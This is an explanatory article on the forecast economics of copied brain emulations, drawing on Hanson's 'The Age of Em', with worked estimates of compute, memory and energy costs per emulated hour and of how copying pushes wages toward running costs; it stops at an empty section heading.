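# The economics of a society of copied brain emulations: how to forecast it and how to judge the forecasts

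## What is being forecast, and on what assumptions

A brain emulation is software that models one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The economics of brain emulation is the study of how wages, jobs and growth would change if somebody did, and if the emulation could do that person's job and run in as many copies as the available computers could support. The fullest forecast is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also spent nine years as a research programmer. Hanson calls an emulation an "em".

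In that forecast, emulations take over most jobs, and competition among copies pushes their pay down to a small multiple of what it costs to run them. They live in a few dense, hot cities and work most of the time, largely in virtual offices. World output doubles every few weeks, instead of every fifteen or twenty years as it does today. Most emulations are task copies, which exist for one short job and then end or retire. Most wages go to about a thousand clans, each consisting of all the copies descended from one scanned person. Biological humans live comfortably at the margins of this society. The forecast is conditional on emulations being cheap to make. Hanson assumes they are and applies standard economics, physics and social science to work out what follows, so his reasoning could be sound even if such a world never arrives.

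### What an emulation is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulating a brain to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding the program, provided they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behavior of its small parts, which are synapses, cells and perhaps clusters of cells. Someone would have to learn how each kind of part changes state in response to its neighbors, record every part and connection in one real brain, and run them all on a computer. If the parts are right, the emulation should act like the original, even though nobody could explain why that person thinks as they do.

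Neuroscientists define emulation more strictly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. The distinction matters to employers because most jobs regularly present situations that no record of the worker's past behavior covers.

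Building an emulation takes three technologies, the first of which is scanning. A laboratory preserves the brain with chemicals, cuts it into sections some tens of nanometers thick and images them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve fiber from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The process destroys the brain, so the first people to be emulated would not survive biologically.

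The next requirement is models of the cells. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strongly each connection acts, how long the signal takes or how readily the receiving cell fires. Researchers have to get those values from living brains, by recording activity and stimulating cells to see how others respond. Finally, an emulation needs computers large enough to run the model and some kind of body, physical or virtual. Hanson expected that an emulation with no connection to the world would go mad.

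### Why copying changes the economics

A loom or a spreadsheet does part of a worker's job, but the worker who operates it stays scarce, because producing another one takes some twenty years of upbringing and then training. A trained emulation can be copied onto blank hardware with its skills, memories and habits, and the copy can start work at once. The two are identical at that moment and diverge afterwards. If a firm starts with one emulated contract lawyer and copies every lawyer it has once a day, it has 1,024 after ten days and a little over a million after twenty, all equally qualified. Only the supply of computers, the money to pay for them and the demand for contracts would limit further copying. Labor becomes something that factories make, which in *The Age of Em* is the main reason growth speeds up so much.

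Emulations can also run at different speeds. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed (the speed of a biological brain) would experience 1,000 subjective hours in each hour of clock time.

Ordinary economics connects copying to wages. Suppose three bakers at a bakery make 300 loaves a day, and a fourth would raise that to 360. The extra 60 loaves are the fourth baker's marginal product. If each loaf brings in $2 after the cost of flour, the bakery gains by hiring the fourth baker at any wage below $120 a day, and if bakeries compete for bakers, the wage ends up near that figure. A fifth baker sharing the same oven might add only 40 loaves. More bakers therefore mean lower pay for all of them, unless bakeries also add ovens.

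An oven complements a baker because a bigger oven makes each hour of baking worth more. A kneading machine substitutes for people who knead for a living, and the cheaper the machine is, the less they can charge. Most machines in history have been partly complements and partly substitutes. An emulated baker with good robot arms would be almost a pure substitute for a human baker, but would still complement ovens, land and everything else that bakers use.

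A subsistence wage just covers what a worker needs to go on working. A bicycle courier earns a subsistence wage if the takings pay for food, rent and repairs and leave nothing over. For an emulation, that wage equals its running cost, which is the cost of the hardware, energy, cooling, space and upkeep needed to keep one copy working for one subjective hour.

### The forecasts from 1994 to 2018

Hanson's 1994 essay in *Extropy*, a small transhumanist magazine, starts from the possibility that artificial intelligence is so hard to design from scratch that computers reach the raw power of a brain well before anyone can program them to think. Scanning a brain would avoid this difficulty. The central character is a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist, and who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Hanson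 argued that a few such lawyers would be enough to push the wage for contract law down to near the lowest that any one of them would accept, and that copies of that one lawyer would then make up a large share of the profession. Total wealth would still rise, and people who owned shares or land could end up richer even as their wages fell.

The essay gives no growth rate. Hanson worked on growth rates between 1998 and 2001, in a model where machines first complement human labor and raise wages, then substitute for it, so that wages fall with the price of computers. A companion paper treated economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. In 2008 Hanson presented the argument to engineers in the *IEEE Spectrum* article "Economics of the Singularity" and debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single self-improving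 AI might advance faster than the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to stay spread across many competitors, with emulations a likely route.

*The Age of Em* came out in 2016, and a revised edition with 18% more text followed in 2018. Its core argument had hardly changed since the 1994 essay. The book adds a great deal of detail, including the pipes that carry cooling water and the personality traits of successful emulations, and gives numbers for things the essay had left vague.

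### The assumptions

The forecast rests on five assumptions.

1. Emulation works. Someone can scan a brain and run a model that acts as its owner would. Hanson's reason for believing this is that physics is local and brain states survive small disturbances, so a good enough model of the parts should exist, however hard it is to find. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that exotic quantum effects matter in the brain, which Hanson found extremely unlikely. Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate question, and the economics needs only the behavior.

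2. Copying is cheap. Once one emulation exists, another costs little more than the hardware it runs on, and that hardware is cheap enough for emulations to undercut human workers.

3. Brains stay too opaque to redesign. People can copy an emulation, change its speed and make a limited set of tweaks, but they cannot usefully rebuild it. The workers therefore remain recognizably human, which is what entitles Hanson to predict their behavior from studies of humans.

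4. Emulations compete for jobs in lightly regulated markets. No government or cartel keeps the number of copies down.

5. Other AI does not yet do most work. Hanson reckoned that when emulations arrive, AI of other kinds will be less than halfway to human abilities, which leaves a substantial period in which employers want emulated labor. Progress since 2018 has put this assumption under more strain than any of the others.

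Hanson makes assumption 4 partly for convenience. He chooses some values because they seem most likely and others because they are simple enough to analyze, and economists usually start from competitive markets. The assumption is more robust than it looks in one respect, since it requires only a few capable people to be willing to be copied. A ban in one country would also achieve little if another country allowed copying, so breaking the assumption would take worldwide restrictions enforced through surveillance.

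Assumption 3 is harder to reconcile with assumption 1. Zanichelli and colleagues note that many scientists want emulations in order to learn how memory and decision-making arise from circuits, and an emulated brain would be far easier to experiment on than a biological one. Successful emulation might therefore gradually reduce the ignorance that the forecast depends on. In 1994 Hanson accepted that the era would end once people could merge minds or split off useful parts of them, but nobody knows how long that would take.

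### How far the technology has come

No animal yet satisfies assumption 1, not even the smallest that researchers have tried to emulate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its wiring map dates from 1986. OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl, but the project has yet to make it follow chemical trails or learn. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and traced the signals between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from those expected from the wiring map, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses.

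Modeling the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues took the connectome of an adult fly's brain, gave more than 127,000 neurons the same simple firing rule, and tuned a single number, the overall strength of a synapse. They checked 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits against experiments, and 91% were correct. That is a striking result for such a crude model, and probably the best evidence so far that much of a brain's function can be predicted from its structure alone. But the tests covered a small part of what a fly does, and a fly's wiring varies unusually little between individuals.

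In March 2026, Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company Eon Systems had connected this model to a virtual body, and he cited 91% "behavior accuracy". The figure matches Shiu's, which came from tests without a body. Eon Systems' technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was far more modest. The model steers the body through only a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that run from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. Engineers set the strength of each neuron's effect by hand, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking movements. Learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

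Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill 2026) describes how a University of Washington team wired a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The creature walked like a real fly. Since no worm's nervous system controls six legs, the realism had to come from the training. Mineault makes a similar complaint about the virtual flies that spread online in September 2026, playing video games and trading cryptocurrency, and says that "we have not uploaded flies".

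Real progress in mapping set off that craze. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links brain to body. It covers over 166,000 neurons, which makes it the largest brain map yet by neuron count, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. They add that modeling the human brain "remains out of reach". 许 reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026) that by November a group at the Janelia research campus had linked nerve-cord cells to each of 96 leg muscles in a virtual fly. When prompted to turn, the model produced activity like that of living flies in the neurons that adjust gait, and activating those neurons made it turn. This is a better kind of test because it checks the model's internal activity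 as well as how the fly walks.

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the 2025 survey is a cubic millimeter. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Simulations have grown much bigger than the maps. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the full human count, on 11.2 million processor cores.

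That last figure is not an estimate for a human emulation. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how densely regions connect, then drew the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. One of their methods saves memory by discarding the synapses and regenerating them from a random seed whenever the program needs them, which works only because no particular synapse matters. In an emulation of a trained lawyer, the particular synapses presumably hold the training, so the computer would have to keep them all.

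The shortage is mostly of data, and mapping brains would have to become much cheaper to fill it. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that checking the traced connections of a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, checking the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a fall toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of one human map to roughly $100 billion. It describes emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, as plausible within the decade.

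The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think one will eventually be built, but that it is likely a few decades away. Hanson's estimate was "within perhaps a century". Either date is a problem for assumption 5, which would have to hold until the first emulations were ready for work.

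## Estimating what one running copy costs

Whether copying is cheap depends mostly on the running cost. A firm pays for a scan once and can spread the cost of training over many copies, but every copy uses hardware and power for as long as it works. The natural unit for this cost is the subjective hour, because the employer is buying the time the emulation experiences. Hanson expects the cost per clock hour to be proportional to speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would then cost 1,000 times as much per clock hour as one running at human speed, but the same per subjective hour.

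With 2026 prices and a popular estimate of the brain's processing needs, running one copy costs about $0.60 an hour. Other defensible inputs give hourly costs from less than a cent to more than $10,000. Most of that spread comes from not knowing how much of the brain's detail an emulation has to include, and little of it comes from computer prices.

### How much processing a brain needs

Engineers measure processing speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

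In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail, based on the number of parts in the brain, the operations needed to update each part and the updates per second. Treating the brain as 100 million populations of neurons takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Modeling individual neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses takes about 10¹⁸. The inputs they list for that level multiply to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten hardly matters here. Dividing each neuron into compartments and tracking each one's electrical state takes 10²², and following every molecule takes 10⁴³. They concluded that if the electrical level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

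Economists now tend to borrow a much lower figure from Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods and consulted more than 30 experts. One method adds up the work needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy use and the physics of computation to set a ceiling. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

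Much of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ comes from how often the computer updates a synapse. With 100 trillion synapses and ten operations per update, a program that updates every synapse each millisecond performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. But most synapses are inactive at any given moment. If the average synapse carries one signal a second, a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives needs 10¹⁵. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such event-driven programs to cut the processing by a few orders of magnitude. They add that the reduction can be smaller in densely connected networks with high firing rates, and that most software for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI) does not yet work this way.

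The compute needed also depends on the neuron model. In the simplest common one, charge builds up and leaks away, and the neuron fires when the charge crosses a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the ion channels that produce the electrical spike, can take over 1,000. For 86 billion neurons, the simple model needs at most 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron at 1,000 operations each need 4 × 10¹⁷, before counting any synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the whole load for a human brain, with updates at fixed intervals, would take a cluster in the class of xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 GPUs could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

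Even that estimate leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories and would be a poor employee. It also leaves out the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. Nobody knows which of these an emulation can do without, so Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is also for a different task, matching what a brain can do given the right software, which might work nothing like a brain. An emulation has to reproduce one particular brain, and the forecast assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to simplify them. For an emulation, the figure therefore looks more like an optimistic estimate than a central one.

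### The yearly cost of owning a computer

Suppose a firm buys a computer for $10,000, uses it for a year and sells it. At 5% interest, the firm gives up $500 that the money could have earned. If computer prices fall 30% in that year, nobody will pay more than $7,000 for the old machine, even if it works perfectly, because a new one now costs $7,000. The year has cost the firm $3,500. If prices had held steady, it would have cost $500. In general:

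yearly cost = price × (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline)

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* calculates what a computer has to earn to be worth buying. It starts from the condition that investors earn the same return on computers as on anything else, which gives Y_M = (I − ln′P)P. Here Y_M is the computer's marginal product, the amount it has to earn. P is its price, I is the interest rate, and ln′P is the proportional rate at which the price changes, which is negative when prices fall. Falling prices raise the required earnings because the buyer could wait and pay less.

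Falling prices make computing cheaper over time. The firm that waits a year and pays $7,000 for its computer has a yearly cost of $2,450. But falling prices also raise the cost of owning a computer this year as a share of its purchase price.

A 30% yearly fall matches Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run trend for ordinary computers, in which processing per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years. Hanson assumed that prices halve every two years, which is nearly the same. Both figures are old. The formula also leaves out wear and assumes that supply keeps up with demand. While computers are scarce, the hardware rent (the market price of using one for a period) can be higher than the formula gives.

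### An hour's work at 2026 prices

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, gives current prices. A server with eight GPUs performs about 30 PFLOP/s and costs about $275,000. The building, cooling, power supply and networking bring the total to about $425,000, and the server draws about 12 kilowatts. The calculation below assumes 5% interest, prices falling 30% a year and electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.

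1. Owning the installed server costs $425,000 × 0.35 = $148,750 a year, or $16.98 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.
2. Electricity costs 12 × $0.08 = $0.96 an hour.
3. The total is $17.94 an hour. If a brain needs 1 PFLOP/s, the server runs 30 copies at human speed, and each costs $0.60 an hour.

If a brain needs only 0.01 PFLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range, the server runs 3,000 copies at $0.006 an hour each, cheap enough to undercut almost any human worker. At 100 PFLOP/s, the top of the range, one copy needs more than three servers and costs $60 an hour, so it would compete only with well-paid professionals.

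*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the computing hardware for one brain-equivalent at about $15,000, close to the server's $14,200 per PFLOP/s. This supports the hardware price, but both figures rely on Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so their agreement doesn't test how much computation the brain needs.

The financial assumptions matter much less than the processing estimate. If prices fell by 10% a year instead of 30%, the copy would cost $0.27 an hour. Strictly, Hanson's equation uses a continuous rate of decline, which is 36% for a 30% yearly fall and gives $0.69. Applying the 30% fall to the building as well as the chips overstates the cost, since buildings hold their value better. If everything except the server lost 5% of its value a year, the cost would be about $0.46.

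The table applies the same price per PFLOP/s to four of the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Processing cost per subjective hour | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | $0.60 | 50 |
| Individual neurons and synapses | 10¹⁸ | $600 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each compartment | 10²² | $6 million | 10,000 |
| Chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | $6 billion | 1,000,000 |

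With prices falling 30% a year, $600 takes 19 years to fall to $0.60, and $6 million takes 45 years to reach the same price. If the electrical level is necessary, cheap emulations are a long way off even with a perfect scan, unless somebody finds a shortcut.

All these costs also assume that the hardware runs at its peak rate, but brain models run far below it. The human-scale simulation by Feng and colleagues sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s, or 1.1% of its machines' combined peak of about 2,200 PFLOP/s, because the processors spent most of their time waiting for data. At that efficiency, a brain needing 1 PFLOP/s of useful work would need hardware with a peak of about 90 PFLOP/s and cost around $54 an hour.

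### Memory and bandwidth

A computer running an emulation has to hold the state of every synapse where the processors can reach it quickly. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) allows seven bytes per synapse: four for its strength, one for the signal's delay and two to identify the receiving neuron. At that size, the 100 trillion synapses in the model by Feng and colleagues would need 700 terabytes. But *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the adult brain one thousand trillion synapses, which would need 7,000 terabytes.

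An eight-GPU server has about one terabyte of fast memory, depending on the chip. One copy therefore needs about 700 servers. At $17.94 an hour each, they cost roughly $12,600 an hour, which is 21,000 times the processing-only figure. With the higher synapse count, the cost is $126,000 an hour.

So memory is the tighter limit by a wide margin. The 700 servers could perform 21,000 PFLOP/s, and a brain that needed 1 PFLOP/s would leave nearly all of that idle. Supercomputers have the same imbalance. The American machine El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so one copy's synapses would fill 13% of its memory while using less than 0.1% of its processing. Processing would become the tighter limit on the servers only if a brain needed more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, as it does in the table's estimate for the electrical level.

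An operator with 700 mostly idle servers would run the emulation faster. The same memory would then support many subjective hours per clock hour, so each would cost less. If there were no other obstacles, running at 21,000 times human speed would bring the cost of a subjective hour back to $0.60.

Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, limits how fast the emulation can run. If each synapse carries one signal per subjective second, the computer has to read the equivalent of the whole synapse table once in that second. Each processor in the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used can read its 32 gigabytes of fast memory in about 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second. Such memory therefore supports at best about 125 times human speed. If the GPU servers did equally well, the $12,600 would fall to about $100 per subjective hour, but GPUs have more memory for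 each unit of bandwidth, so a few hundred dollars is more realistic. Higher firing rates would increase the cost further.

The servers also have to send signals to one another. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message was 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages sent one by one would use only about 4% of a link's capacity, so the team put much of its work into bundling them.

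*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 GPUs. Memory limited how many neurons fitted on each GPU. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. An hour of simulated activity would therefore take at least 910,000 GPU-hours. Even at ten cents per GPU-hour, that would cost $91,000, for a model with no learning and fewer synapses than a real brain.

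Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed is also less accurate once memory costs are included. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed still has 700 terabytes of state, so slowing it down saves very little unless the operator keeps it on cheap storage and occasionally loads it for a short, fast burst. That might suit a retired emulation, but not one that has to respond promptly.

Better engineering could reduce the memory needed a good deal. Storing each synapse's strength in one byte instead of four would cut the total to 400 terabytes. Chips designed for brain models keep memory next to the processing, and the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, holds 128 billion synapses. A human brain would need about 780 of these systems. But working programs also need memory for indexes and buffers, which raises the total. In tests by Feng and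 colleagues, storing the synapses took about three times as much memory as regenerating random ones on demand, and an emulation of a real person would have to store them.

Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom regarded processing as the more serious obstacle, but Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and the links between chips. Projecting the running cost from the price of processing alone will therefore probably overstate how fast it falls.

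### Surroundings, upkeep and backups

An emulation also needs a virtual body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 0.1 PFLOP/s for a detailed body and several tenths of a PFLOP/s for surroundings that convince all the senses. They called this a minuscule fraction of the total, which was true for the brain models they had in mind but not for a brain that needs only 1 PFLOP/s. If the body and surroundings together took 0.5 PFLOP/s, they would add $0.30 an hour to the $0.60 for the brain. An employer could spend less by simulating a plain office, since a working emulation needs only adequate surroundings.

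If replacing failed parts costs 5% of the server's price each year, repairs add only about five cents an hour to the cost of running each of the 30 copies. The $425,000 includes the building but not the rent on land in a crowded city.

The cost of backups also depends on memory. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At an assumed $10 per terabyte of disk, one full copy of 700 terabytes costs $7,000 to store, and twelve copies per subjective hour would cost far more than the hour's labor is worth. Saving only the synapses that have changed, as ordinary backup software does with files, would cut the cost enormously, but the exact saving depends on how many synapses change in five subjective minutes.

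Making a new working copy means moving the same 700 terabytes. The transfer takes about an hour over one link with the capacity of a node in Feng's supercomputer, or about five seconds over 700 such links in parallel. Most of the cost is the hardware to receive the copy.

### Energy, cooling and reversible computing

In the $0.60 example, each copy draws 400 watts, about twenty times as much as a human brain. The electricity costs 3.2 cents an hour, or 5% of the total. Electricity plus everything in the installed price except the server, including the building and the network, makes up 39%. Hanson (2013) argued in *A Future Of Pipes* that energy and cooling will make up half of the cost in the long run, because computers will have to become reversible.

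Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Ordinary circuits erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes two inputs and gives one output, and when the output is 0, there is no way to tell which inputs produced it. The minimum heat per bit is tiny, but a room-temperature computer with 10¹² transistors, each switching 10¹² times a second, would lose about 3 kilowatts this way, according to American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards*.

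A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it rarely has to erase anything. To get the full benefit, its circuits must also change their voltages gradually, because abrupt changes waste energy as heat. Running a gate at half the speed then halves the energy it uses per operation. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that it can be worthwhile to use more chips and run each one slowly.

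How slowly depends on the price of chips. Suppose a processor costs p an hour to rent and runs at speed s. Its energy per operation is proportional to s, so its energy and cooling cost per hour is proportional to s², say qs². The cost of a unit of work is then:

p/s + qs

Running faster spreads the rent over more work but uses more energy per unit of work. With p at 4 cents and q at 1 cent, a unit of work costs 5 cents at speed 1 (4 for hardware and 1 for energy) and 5 cents at speed 4 (1 for hardware and 4 for energy). The cheapest speed is 2, where hardware and energy cost 2 cents each. The two costs are always equal at the cheapest speed, because their sum is smallest where p = qs². The lowest cost per unit of work is 2√(pq).

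The equal split between energy and hardware spending depends on energy per operation rising in proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of speed, the cheapest mix would spend half as much on energy as on hardware. Chips that leak power even when they run slowly would raise the energy share. The equal split also requires that the operator can divide the work among any number of slow processors. This suits a brain, in which billions of neurons work at once, but the memory and communication limits also restrict how far the work can be divided.

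An emulation also never finishes its computation. The standard results on reversible computing concern a machine that returns an answer and can then run backwards to clear its intermediate results. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) asked whether something that runs indefinitely, observing the world and talking to others, must erase extra bits. In *The Age of Em*, he describes emulations that exchange messages and later cooperate to reverse them within an agreed period. This seems workable among emulations in one data center, but less so for an emulation that deals with outside customers.

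Reversible hardware is at an early stage. Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis* describes prototype chips from Vaire Computing. Hanson expected the energy used by each gate to reach the erasure limit around 2035, but that date now looks too early. The server in the example uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase some 140 million bits at the minimum energy. Even if one operation involves a few thousand gates, ordinary chips can still improve a lot before the limit forces a switch to reversible ones.

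If the switch does come, cheaper chips will lower the running cost less than they do now. The lowest cost is 2√(pq), so a fourfold fall in the price of hardware only halves it, unless energy costs fall as well. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, describes hardware and energy costs falling together, so that the subsistence wage falls as fast as the price of computing.

The book's claims about energy also imply a running cost. Hanson expects an emulation on reversible hardware to use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour costs 0.16 cents an hour. If cooling costs the same as the electricity, and hardware costs as much as both combined, the total is about 0.6 cents an hour. That is a hundredth of the processing-only estimate at 2026 prices, and about one two-millionth of the cost of running one copy at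 human speed on enough of today's rented servers to hold its synapses.

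## Working out the wage from the cost of a copy

The running cost sets a floor under the wage, because a copy that earns less than it costs to run will lose its computer unless somebody subsidizes it. It takes another argument to show that the wage falls most of the way to that floor, and Hanson made that argument in 1994 using the example of a contract lawyer.

### From one lawyer to a whole trade

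The lawyer is already an emulation, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start without them. She agrees if the copy's wages, plus the income from any wealth it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start in debt.

Suppose the copy borrows $14,000 for a computer, roughly the 2026 price of enough processing to run one brain at 1 PFLOP/s. With 5% interest, it owes the lender $14,700 after a year. A copy that works 12 hours a day works 4,380 hours a year, so the loan takes $3.36 out of each hour's pay. If contract lawyers earn $60 an hour, a copy doing that work can easily afford the loan. Without loans, the number of copies would depend on how much emulations had saved. Hanson suggested that lenders could discourage default by refusing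 anyone whose fellow copies had defaulted on purpose, or by lending to the whole clan.

Now suppose that three emulated lawyers are willing to make copies. The first will make them if each copy can earn at least $20 an hour, the second at least $10 and the third at least $5. These minimums include loan repayments. At $60, all three make copies. Each copy adds to the supply of contract work, so clients pay less for it. The first lawyer stops when pay falls below $20 and the second when it falls below $10, but the third continues until it reaches $5. Pay would still fall to $5 if a thousand other lawyers refused on principle to make copies, because the third lawyer can supply as many as clients want.

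However, pay falls from $10 to $5 only if the third lawyer's copies compete with one another, or if a fourth lawyer is also willing to work for about $5. Without that competition, her copies can act together and have no reason to charge less than $9.99, since nobody else will work for under $10. In a footnote, Hanson requires that there be enough willing lawyers that they can't effectively conspire to keep pay high. In another, he specifies that wages here are per product, not per hour, so a fast worker can undercut a slow one who would accept less for an hour's work.

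The argument also covers trades that no emulation has learned. If the pay exceeds some emulation's minimum by enough to cover the cost of learning the trade, a copy can borrow the money and learn it. This takes longer, because people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and each job is a little different. Pay in such trades would probably fall over some years of subjective experience.

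Some emulations might let anyone copy them. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, called such workers open source and imagined them offering, "Turn me on, pay for my hardware, and I will do your jobs." Other workers could then charge extra only for being better than the open-source ones.

### The wage formula

Hanson condensed the argument into one sentence in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can make plenty of suitable computers quickly, the wage for each type of job has to fall to the sum of three things. They are the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. To get an hourly wage, the training cost also has to be divided by the hours each copy works:

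w = r + e + T/(N × H) + m

Here w is the wage per subjective hour, r is the hardware rent, and e is the cost of energy, cooling, space and upkeep. T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of copies that share this cost, H is the number of hours each copy works before it retires or ends, and m is the extra payoff.

Suppose training a tax specialist costs $2 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours. If the clan sells the work of only one copy, training adds $200 to the hourly wage. With 1,000 copies it adds 20 cents, and with a million it adds a fiftieth of a cent. Pay in a common occupation should therefore be very close to the cost of hardware and utilities, while an obscure specialty could pay many times more, even if both are equally difficult.

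A copy also occupies its computer while it rests. If it works 12 hours in every 24 and running it costs $0.60 an hour, it has to earn $1.20 for each hour of work. If it works eight hours and rests for 16, it has to earn $1.80. A task copy that works for eight hours and then ends avoids the cost of resting. Hanson, quoted by io9, expects most workers to be of this kind for that reason.

General ability does not appear in the formula. Employers now pay more for unusually clever or healthy people because there are few of them, but an emulation of such a person can be as common as any other. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects wages to compensate for the cost of training but not much for other differences. Since lawyers would be less expensive relative to janitors, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

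The extra payoff m comes from the difficulty of attracting a second competitor. Suppose one clan has learned a trade that offers 10 million hours of work. A second clan that expects half of those hours must earn 40 cents an hour above the running cost to recover the $2 million it spends on training. But once both clans have paid for their training, each gains by accepting any job that pays more than the running cost. If the second clan foresees a price war, it will stay out, and the first can keep setting its own price. The second clan enters only if it expects pay to stay high enough to make the risk worthwhile.

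Being the best in the world at a task adds little to a clan's wage. In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new material for the paperback, Hanson considers 10 billion people whose ability follows a bell curve. On average, the best of them is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean but only 0.147 above the second best. If productivity varies as wages do today, the best person at a task produces four to five times as much as the median person, but only a little over 3% more than the runner-up. An employer can hire any number of copies of the runner-up, so the best clan can charge only that 3% more, or about two cents on a wage of $0.60.

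Hanson converted the 3% into 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour working day. He gave reasons for thinking this too low, including that the best clans might coordinate and that real abilities often have more extreme outliers than a bell curve has. If the best clan led the next by 10%, roughly the gap between successive people at the top of the world rich list, it could take an extra hour of leisure a day. A reader added that the best person's lead over the median grows enormously as tasks become harder, and becomes infinite when most people can't do the task at all. But the premium depends on the lead over the runner-up, which may grow much less.

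### How close to cost the wage gets

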